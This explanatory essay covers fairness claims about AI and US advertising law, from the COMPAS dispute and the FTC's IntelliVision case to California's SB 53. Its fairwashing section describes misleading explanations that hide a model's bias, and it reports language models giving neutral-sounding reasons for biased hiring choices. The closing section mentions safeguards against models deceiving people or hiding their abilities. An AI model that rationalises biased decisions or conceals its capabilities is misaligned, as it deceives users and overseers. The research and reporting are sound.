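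These theorems arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, the formula requires the ratio of FPR to TPR to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants whenever the predictive values match.

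Vendors should not be able to use the theorems to excuse every gap, though. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who use these tools rarely need exact equality. It reports experiments on five real datasets in which many models came close to equality on several measures at once, even with moderate differences in base rates. Likewise, if group B in the screening example had 400 qualified applicants instead of 200, the same tool would have predictive values of 89% and 84% and selection rates of 45% and 38%, which pass the four-fifths rule. With 200, the gaps exceed any reasonable margin.

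All of this assumes that someone knows who is truly qualified. Bargh notes that reliable information about this is not always available. An employer may have only ratings from past managers, and if those managers underrated group B, a tool with equal error rates measured against their ratings will repeat the mistake. Predicting reoffending has the same problem, because the data usually record arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

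### Meanings that are not statistical

Some companies call their system "unbiased" when they mean only that it does not use race or sex as an input. COMPAS does not use race either. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, 2021) describes this approach, "fairness through unawareness", as thoroughly discredited. Other details, such as the college an applicant attended, can reveal race. A company that collects no data on race also cannot check its results for racial bias.

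A stricter version requires that irrelevant traits have no effect on the decision, whether or not the system receives them directly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in race or gender. The models should have declined to choose, but they did not do so reliably. The paper also tested whether models picked the better candidate when there was one, because a system that chose at random would treat the groups equally but be useless to an employer. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but several other models did worse.

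"Unbiased" can also describe what developers intended. The White House budget office's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) defines two principles for language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Federal agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A model could satisfy the neutrality principle and still reject more women than men if its developers didn't intend that.

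Finally, a company may use "unbiased" to mean that it took care in building the system. The dataset builders whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed said fairness included diverse data, fair pay for the people who supply and label it, and openness about the result. One objected to the assumption that fairness can be measured. When "unbiased" means this kind of care, it is a promise about the process, but customers will probably think it describes the system.

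### How a true claim can mislead

Because there are so many fairness measures, a company can run them all and publish the one that looks best. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They use the COMPAS dispute as an illustration but do not accuse either side of doing this on purpose.

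The choice of which groups to compare matters as much. Suppose a tool accepts 50% of black men, 30% of black women, 30% of white men and 50% of white women, and the four groups are the same size. Its acceptance rate is then 40% for black applicants, white applicants, men and women alike. A report that covered race and sex separately would show no gap.

A small test can hide a gap too. If a company tests 50 applicants from each group and finds selection rates of 46% and 36%, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points either way. The company can truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" even though the real gap may be 10 points or more. Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend publishing confidence intervals, which show this uncertainty, and registering tests with a neutral party before running them, a practice borrowed from science.

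The people a tool is tested on may also differ from those it is later used on. If the vendor of the screening tool tested it on samples in which half of each group was qualified, it would find selection rates of 45% and predictive values of 89% for both groups, and every measure would show perfect fairness. The gaps would return when the employer used the tool on group B's real applicants. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and others in which this happened with hiring data. After the researchers resampled the data to equalise base rates, standard measures suggested parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

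If a tool produces a score, the result of a fairness test depends on the cut-off. Chouldechova found that COMPAS had equal predictive value only if "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above some higher number. If a company tests at one cut-off but lets customers choose another, its test doesn't establish that the tool is fair as they use it.

### Explanations that hide unfairness

A company can also mislead people about why its system makes its decisions. Many AI models are too complicated for a person to follow, so companies may explain them with a simpler model that gives mostly the same answers. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a dishonest company could build a simple model that looks much fairer than the real one. They called this fairwashing, which they defined as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

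Researchers started with a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of favourable predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. Their program then searched for short lists of if-then rules that reproduced the model's predictions, with a penalty for unfairness. The best list matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditor who saw only the rules would conclude that the system was less than half as unfair as it was. For individual complaints, the program found an explanation with no measured unfairness for every rejected woman in the test.

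The trick worked less well on the COMPAS data, where the best rule list disagreed with the model about a quarter of the time, which an auditor might have noticed. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a later study with four datasets, produced explanations that were at least 50% less unfair than the models they described. These explanations still matched more than 81% of the models' decisions on the COMPAS data and at least 90% on the other datasets. They also worked for people outside the group they were built for and for other models, so an auditor cannot expect to expose them just by trying new cases.

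Auditors can detect fairwashing, but not reliably. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a method that compares two sources of data about a system to find inconsistencies. The method detected one kind of manipulation 80% of the time and another 57% of the time.

These experiments show that fairwashing is feasible, but not that companies do it. Language models can also give misleading explanations without anyone planning it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to explain their hiring decisions. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for choices that the experiment showed to be biased.

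### Do bias tests of language models predict behaviour in use?

A language model can write stories, answer medical questions and sort job applications, so it has no single error rate. Developers often use standard sets of questions to test for bias instead. The best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes, for instance by answering that a boy is better at maths than a girl when the question gives almost no information about either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still included a section on BBQ in a 2026 model report.

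Good scores on such tests may be poor evidence of fairness in ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) gave seven models three standard-style tests of gender stereotypes about jobs, then had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the writing tasks. Results on one writing task did not predict results on another. The study covered only one kind of bias and the models are now old, but later work had similar results. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models in nine areas of use and found none that was fair in all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest, GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on one mental-health dataset and 0.10 on another.

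Tests built around a particular job are more informative. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, with one typical of black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected candidates with white-sounding names for interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. A claim about "GPT" in general would therefore be meaningless, because OpenAI's models went from favouring white-sounding names to favouring black-sounding ones to showing no measurable preference.

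Even these results depend on the details of the test. Karvonen and Marks found very little bias in simple hiring tests where the models were told to avoid it. When they added realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. A vendor could therefore pass the simple test honestly and still sell a product that discriminates once a customer adds a company description. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap to below 2.5% in every setting they tried by adjusting the parts of the models' internal calculations that represent race and gender.

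### What a provable claim would have to state

A claim that outsiders could check would need to state:

- **The metric**, including any cut-off, since equal error rates and equal selection rates are different promises.
- **The groups**, including combinations such as black women.
- **The data**: who was in the test, what the base rates were, and how the testers decided which answers were right.
- **The margin**, meaning the largest gap the company counts as fair and the uncertainty in its measurement.
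- **The version** of the model, with the instructions and settings that customers will use.
- **The date** of the test.

For example, a vendor might cite a March 2026 test of version 4.2 of its screening tool on 20,000 past applicants for warehouse jobs. It might say that, at the default cut-off, the tool's false-positive and false-negative rates differed by less than three percentage points between men and women, with 95% confidence. A claim this detailed makes poor advertising, but another tester with the same data could prove it wrong.

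Anthropic published a claim with several of these elements in 2026, when it reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness on political questions and released its method and test data. Such scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using OpenAI's GPT-5 to re-grade some answers that Claude had graded. The results for one model, Llama 4, changed noticeably, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for polite answers that did not do what the user had asked. A claim that relies on an AI grader should therefore name the grader.

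Even a complete fairness claim covers only the system the testers saw. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) proved in *Fairness Auditing* that a test on a limited number of cases cannot guarantee that the model a company later deploys is as fair as the one it submitted, although a larger test leaves less room for cheating.

The claim "performs with zero racial bias" leaves out nearly everything on the list, and no test on a sample of people can prove that a gap is exactly zero. If the screening tool's false-positive rate is about 10% in each of two groups, measuring the gap to within one percentage point would take roughly 7,000 unqualified applicants from each group.

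## When is a fairness claim illegal advertising?

A company breaks US advertising law if it makes a fairness claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It also breaks the law if it lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if the claim later proves true.

### How deception law works

The FTC's authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which since 1938 has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The agency set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement and still uses it. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, summarizes deception under this test as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way.

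The FTC first looks at what the company conveyed, either explicitly or by implication. Leaving out a fact can also mislead, for instance if a company reports equal results for men and women without saying that it measured only applicants for one kind of job.

The agency then considers what reasonable customers would take from the advertisement as a whole. It doesn't have to find anyone the advertisement actually fooled, as Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, points out. If a company aims its marketing at specialists, the FTC considers how a reasonable specialist would read it. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes case law under which an accurate paragraph further down the page does not excuse a misleading headline.

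The claim must also be material. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a material claim is one that affects a customer's conduct or decision about a product. The FTC usually presumes that explicit claims are material, reasoning that companies do not advertise things their customers don't care about. An employer buying screening software has reason to care whether it is biased, because rejected applicants may sue the employer.

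Under a 1984 FTC statement, advertisers must have evidence for a claim before they make it. How much they need depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that writes "tests prove our tool is unbiased" must already have those tests. If it runs its first bias test after the advertisement appears, it has broken the rule, although the FTC may consider the results when it decides whether to bring a case.

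The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Section 5 can therefore cover the kind of ethics-washing that practitioners described to Wang and colleagues, in which a company means what it says about fairness but never funds the work.

The law on deceptive advertising does not cover puffery. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's submission to the FTC, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the agency leaves alone claims that nobody can objectively verify. In one of their examples, campaigners asked the FTC in 2004 to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the chairman, declined because the agency could not judge the slogan without judging the news coverage. In 2017 Fox changed the slogan to "Most watched. Most trusted.", and an outsider could check only the "most watched" part.

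The claim that a product "performs with zero racial bias" can be tested, but "We build AI responsibly" is about as hard to test as the slogan "Fair and Balanced".

### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers and installers, who built it into other products. Its parent company, Nice North America, sold a home security system and a smart-home touch panel that used the software to recognise their owners' faces. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, concerns claims that IntelliVision made on its website and in presentations to trade customers. It made the bias claims from late 2018 to early 2024.

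| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | The company had no testing to support this |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Its algorithms were outside the top 100 on one government measure |
| Trained on "millions of faces" | It used images of about 100,000 people and made altered copies of them |
| A photo or video could not fool the software | The company's testing was not sufficient to support this |

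The government results came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms and publishes how their errors vary between groups. NIST has found that many algorithms produce significantly more false matches for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European faces, and more for women than for men. In a false match, the software mistakes one person for another, which on a door panel could let a stranger in.

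IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company kept advertising zero bias after submitting its software to tests that showed otherwise. Its accuracy was better than the complaint might suggest. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, an algorithm from 2022 ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test, which measures searches for a face in a database, though neither rank supports a claim to be among the best on the market.

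The claim about training data matters for fairness as well as accuracy. Altered copies of one person's face may help software handle poor lighting, but they give it no information about people who look different from anyone in the original set.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's accuracy and training claims were false or misleading, but that its bias claims were either false or misleading or unsubstantiated. This spared the agency from having to define bias, and the complaint gives no figure for the gaps between groups. The word "zero" made the FTC's case easier, because any gap contradicts it. If the company had claimed "low bias", the FTC would have needed some idea of what counts as low.

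The FTC's complaint does not describe anyone the software locked out or misidentified, and the agency did not need to identify such a person to bring the case.

In December 2024 the commissioners voted 5–0 to issue the complaint and accept a settlement with IntelliVision, according to the FTC. They received no public comments and voted 5–0 again to make the order final. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported the announcement on 14 January 2025.

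According to the FTC, the final order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the accuracy of its software, its ability to detect spoofing, or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company also may not claim that the software is accurate, effective or unbiased unless it has and relies on competent and reliable testing. The order does not require the software to be fair, so IntelliVision can keep selling a biased product if it stops calling it unbiased.

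Each later violation of the order can cost up to $51,744, but the FTC announced no fine or refunds for the earlier claims. Its power to collect money for a first offence is limited. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the agency obtained most refunds in fraud cases under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act for forty years, until the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not authorise it to obtain money for breaches of Section 5. The commissioners have asked Congress to restore the power. For now, a company can advertise "zero bias" for five years, settle, and face a serious financial penalty only if it makes such a claim again.

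### What "unbiased" commits a company to

Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted for the whole complaint but wrote separately about the bias charge in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He worried that people would think the FTC had defined "unbiased" as having equal false-positive and false-negative rates across race and sex. He thought this was not necessarily the only or best definition. Another might depend on whether the developers intended to discriminate, or on how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities. A third might excuse disparities that reflect real differences between groups, or gaps in knowledge that would cost too much to fill. He wrote that the question of definition is "open to philosophical and political dispute".

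IntelliVision, however, had never told its customers which definition it meant, so Ferguson concluded that it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim. One such interpretation was equal error rates, which the software did not have, so the claim was false or unsubstantiated. He based this on older FTC policy, under which a seller is liable if one of several reasonable meanings is false and should generally be aware of reasonable meanings it did not intend.

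For face recognition, this rule is demanding but possible to meet. A vendor can in principle give every group the same rate of false matches and the same rate of missed matches, and few people would expect much more from a door panel advertised as unbiased.

An employer buying hiring software could reasonably take "unbiased" to mean equal selection rates, equal error rates or equal predictive value. No useful tool can have all three when the groups' base rates differ, so the vendor cannot have evidence for all three. On Ferguson's reasoning, an unqualified claim that such a tool is "unbiased" would therefore be unlawful, however much testing the vendor had done.

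A vendor might avoid this conclusion. If the groups differ only slightly, the tool might come close enough on every measure. The FTC has promised to challenge claims only as customers could reasonably interpret them, so a vendor could argue that its customers would never take the claim to mean, say, equal predictive value. The agency could answer with a survey of those customers. No court has considered the argument, because IntelliVision settled and Ferguson wrote only for himself.

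A vendor can also avoid the problem by naming the metric, groups and test in its claim. The claim then has one main interpretation, and the vendor needs evidence only for that. The definition must be as prominent as the claim, since a footnote will not correct a headline that says "bias-free".

This way out lets a company choose the least demanding definition available, a weakness that Ferguson does not discuss. A company could say, clearly and truthfully, "By unbiased we mean that our software does not take race as an input", and then sell a tool that rejects far more black applicants than white ones. Deception law can require a company's claims to match the facts, but it does not set a standard of fairness.

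### The FTC's other AI cases

Most of the FTC's cases about AI marketing concern claims about what a product can do or how much buyers will earn from it. In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases including one against DoNotPay, whose chatbot could supposedly replace a human lawyer. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test found it 53% accurate on ordinary writing. It also sued Air AI over claims about its conversational software and what buyers could earn with it. The case against Cox Media Group concerned an advertising service that supposedly used conversations overheard by people's devices.

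None of these cases was about fairness. Capability claims are easier to challenge, because a regulator can compare a claimed accuracy of 98% with a measured 53% without first deciding what accuracy means. Even in the IntelliVision case, only one of the three charges was about bias.

FTC orders are not necessarily permanent, either. In 2024 Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, accepted an order over a feature that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025 and, according to PPC Land, later cited this as evidence that it takes care not to burden AI innovation. The FTC had alleged that Rytr's tool could help other people deceive, whereas IntelliVision had made the false claims itself. The Rytr decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the IntelliVision order will last, but it shows that a new majority can undo its predecessors' settlements.

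The FTC has also given up treating discrimination itself as an "unfair" practice under Section 5. On this theory, it could act against a biased product even if the maker had made no claims about bias. The agency began taking this approach under Lina Khan, then its chair, in an October 2022 settlement with a car dealer. In 2023, Khan joined three other federal agencies in a pledge to uphold fairness and equality as automated systems spread, according to the FTC.

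The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, from August 2026, abandons that theory. The agency says that Section 5 does not ban discrimination. It will also stop bringing disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that harm one group more than another without requiring proof of intent. A footnote lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies", so a vendor that relies on that rule to call its product fair may not persuade the current commissioners. The commission has only two members, both Republicans. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that President Trump fired the two Democrats in March 2025 and that the Supreme Court upheld his power to fire them in June 2026.

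Without that option, the FTC's main tool against biased AI under Section 5 is the ban on deception, which applies only to companies that say something misleading. A vendor that makes no fairness claims about a biased product therefore faces less risk of FTC action than one that sells the same product as "bias-free".

### The July 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which some attempts to reduce bias could count as deceptive. The president had ordered it to act through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI in place of differing state laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The proposal came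 almost four months after the order's deadline. The commissioners approved it 2–0 and invited comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026).

The FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. According to PPC Land, it cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC says customers therefore expect truthful, accurate answers, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal is likely to deceive them. Its example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

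To show that such distortions matter to customers, the FTC cites a figure from a *Forbes* column that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking of AI answers. Steering a system can be deceptive whatever the company's motive, whether it is to make a profit, influence public opinion or comply with a state law.

Under the proposal, ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits, do not break the law, though a company might break it by understating how often they happen. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no concerns either.

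A company may also pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells its customers. The more its system departs from what they expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be, and a line in the terms of service is not enough. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC does not clearly define terms such as "objectivity" and "best output". It is also unclear whether a company could simply state that its system follows anti-discrimination law.

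Ferguson's concurrence already makes fairness claims risky, and the proposal adds the opposite risk. Suppose a vendor advertises a hiring tool as "accurate and unbiased". Under the concurrence, it needs evidence that the tool treats groups equally in every sense a customer might reasonably expect. Under the proposal, if it adjusts the scores to produce that result without telling customers, the FTC could say it has deceived those who expected the most accurate scores. The vendor can satisfy both only by explaining what it means by "unbiased" and what it did to make the tool fit that description.

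But a company can sometimes reduce bias and still give users what they asked for. When Karvonen and Marks adjusted how language models handled race and gender in hiring tests, the models became less likely to prefer one of two equally qualified people. An employer who asks for the best candidate presumably wants that, so the adjustment should not count as steering, even on the FTC's theory. The FTC has a better case for disclosure when a company raises one group's scores to equalise selection rates even though a smaller share of its members are qualified.

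### Objections to the proposal

*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) gives the most detailed legal criticism. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, advised Lina Khan at the FTC, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument relies on the agency's own precedents.

Moriarty notes that the proposal is less radical than it sounds. The FTC's legal analysis covers what companies say about their chatbots, not what the chatbots say about politics, so a company may build a left-leaning chatbot if it does not suggest otherwise. But he objects that the FTC treats nearly every AI company as having suggested otherwise. It finds an implied promise of neutrality in general marketing and in what it calls the "inherent value proposition" of AI as a tool for solving problems. On that view, a company could break the promise without ever having mentioned bias.

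The FTC rejected a similar theory in the 1980s. In a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the agency's staff argued that selling a tractor implied it was reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call this deception, because treating pure silence as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits". They instead held the company responsible under the ban on unfair practices, which depends on injury to consumers. Moriarty suspects that Ferguson avoided that route because he distrusts claims of injury that nobody can measure.

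If the FTC's reasoning is sound, it also applies to many things besides ideology. Users might reasonably expect a chatbot to keep their data secure, recommend products without favouring advertisers, and be trained only on lawfully acquired material. A company that fails to meet any of these expectations without a prominent warning would be deceiving its users. Moriarty therefore thinks that an order meant to reduce regulation has produced a plan for more regulation, which a future FTC could use.

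Moriarty also accuses Ferguson of inconsistency. The FTC had earlier referred a complaint against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, to the Justice Department. Ferguson dissented, saying that the FTC had misread Section 5 and that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. Around that time, several states sued Snap for saying that its chatbot was safe for children. Moriarty finds it hard to see why a false promise of safety should be harder to police than an unstated promise of neutrality. He concedes that the FTC's complaint is not public and that there may be an explanation.

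Groups that often disagree share the free-speech objection. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot police promises of objectivity without deciding what is objective, which is why Muris took no action against "Fair and Balanced". They do not think the FTC could have enforced *Encyclopedia Americana*'s 1922 promise to be free of "prejudice or bias of any kind" either. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. In *Public Comment re*, a submission from the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn that replacing many regulators with one solves nothing if the rules still burden innovation and expression. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

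The objection is strong for a chatbot's answers about history or politics, but it does not protect a company like IntelliVision. Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC may act against easily disproved claims in advertising for a publication, though they think it should do so only where health is at stake. In 1967, for example, the FTC acted against a publisher whose advertisements promised that readers of a health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases. Claims about a face recognition program's error rates are easier to check than that promise.

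ACLU (2026), a submission from the American Civil Liberties Union, draws a more useful line between speech and conduct. A developer's choices about what a chatbot says are often protected speech, but using AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat is conduct, and governments may regulate discrimination in it. The organisation also disputes the FTC's account of what customers expect, saying the agency offers no evidence that people expect AI systems to ignore anti-discrimination law. It thinks they probably expect the opposite. The FTC itself accepts that users do not expect a system to produce clearly illegal content.

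Civil rights and consumer groups reject the assumption that fairness costs accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the agency is ignoring more than a decade of research. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would make the recommendations both fairer and more accurate.

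These groups are right that fairness and accuracy often go together, but wrong that they always do. The National Consumer Law Center also overstates the FTC's position in saying that the agency considers any attempt to remove bias deceptive. The proposal targets undisclosed changes that depart from what users want. Its real flaw is that it gives developers little help in telling those changes from ordinary corrections, so a cautious company might stop making both.

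### Colorado's law

Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that might push companies into deception. Its original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in how a system affected protected groups. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April, the court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law.

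The legislature then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which became law on 14 May, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on telling people when automated systems make important decisions about them and giving them certain rights. According to Moriarty, it measures bias by existing civil rights laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. PPC Land reports that the April court order also covers legislation amending the original act, which may complicate enforcement.

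The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It objects that AI companies could still be liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way. To reduce that risk, a developer might alter its system's outputs without disclosing it. The FTC argues that obeying state law would not excuse this, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

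That last point is true but may not apply here. Courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. Moriarty points out that a developer could obey both by telling customers what it had changed, and the FTC also offers disclosure as a solution. Nothing in the FTC's account suggests that Colorado requires companies to hide their adjustments. That leaves obstruction, a doctrine that later cases have narrowed and that Ferguson called "incoherent" when he was a lawyer for Virginia. Moriarty also notes that the proposal never states that Colorado's law is invalid, only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal law.

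The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. It had appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July with no effective date. Even a final version would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes policy statements as normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency gives. To penalise a company, the FTC would still have to show that the company had broken Section 5, not just the policy.

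### State attorneys general

States have their own laws against deceptive advertising, and some attorneys general have said that these cover claims about bias. In January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published a legal advisory on how existing state law applies to AI. He warned that it may be unlawful to claim without basis that a system is accurate, meets a particular standard or is free from bias. In April 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general had given a similar warning about untested claims.

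California's position is close to the FTC's in the IntelliVision case, but the state can seek penalties without waiting for a company to break an earlier order. Its unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. California's warnings should also survive the FTC's argument about federal law, because forbidding unsupported claims of being "bias-free" does not require companies to deceive customers.

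## Can a company be held to its published principles and safety commitments?

A company's published promise about its future conduct normally isn't legally binding. In the United States, a promise becomes a contract only if someone gives something in return for it, and nobody gives a company anything in return for posting its AI principles. Someone who lost out by relying on a promise can sometimes sue without a contract, but they would have to show that their reliance was reasonable, which is hard when the company was free to edit the page. Deception law doesn't solve this, because a company can make a promise sincerely and break it later. So when Google deleted its promise not to build weapons, its employees and critics could complain but had no obvious legal case. Researchers have scored companies on how well they keep such commitments, but a low score carries no penalty.

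Governments can, however, give a promise legal force. A legislature can require companies to follow the safety documents they publish, a state can treat an assurance about safety like any other advertising claim, and a regulator can demand commitments from a company that needs its permission. OpenAI has faced all three since October 2025, so most of the evidence comes from one company, and nearly all of it is about safety.

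### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

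The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The law does not prescribe an approach, but the framework must describe the company's own approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards then apply, whether outsiders test the model, and how the company manages the risks of using it internally.

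The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years.

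A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so its promises about process become legal duties. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with the framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation.

There is an exception, but only for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that skips a step in its framework cannot use the exception, even if it was sincere when it wrote the document.

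Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, among other changes. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework, so holding it to account depends heavily on employees who report violations. SB 53 forbids companies to punish certain staff for reporting violations to the attorney general, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another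 team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, this category means that OpenAI thinks a model could help someone do significant harm through hacking.

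The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Google's edits to its responsible AI page, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. It said the framework required special safeguards for a model in this category, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI denied this and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the framework requires those safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed.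 But it also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using other tests as proxies.

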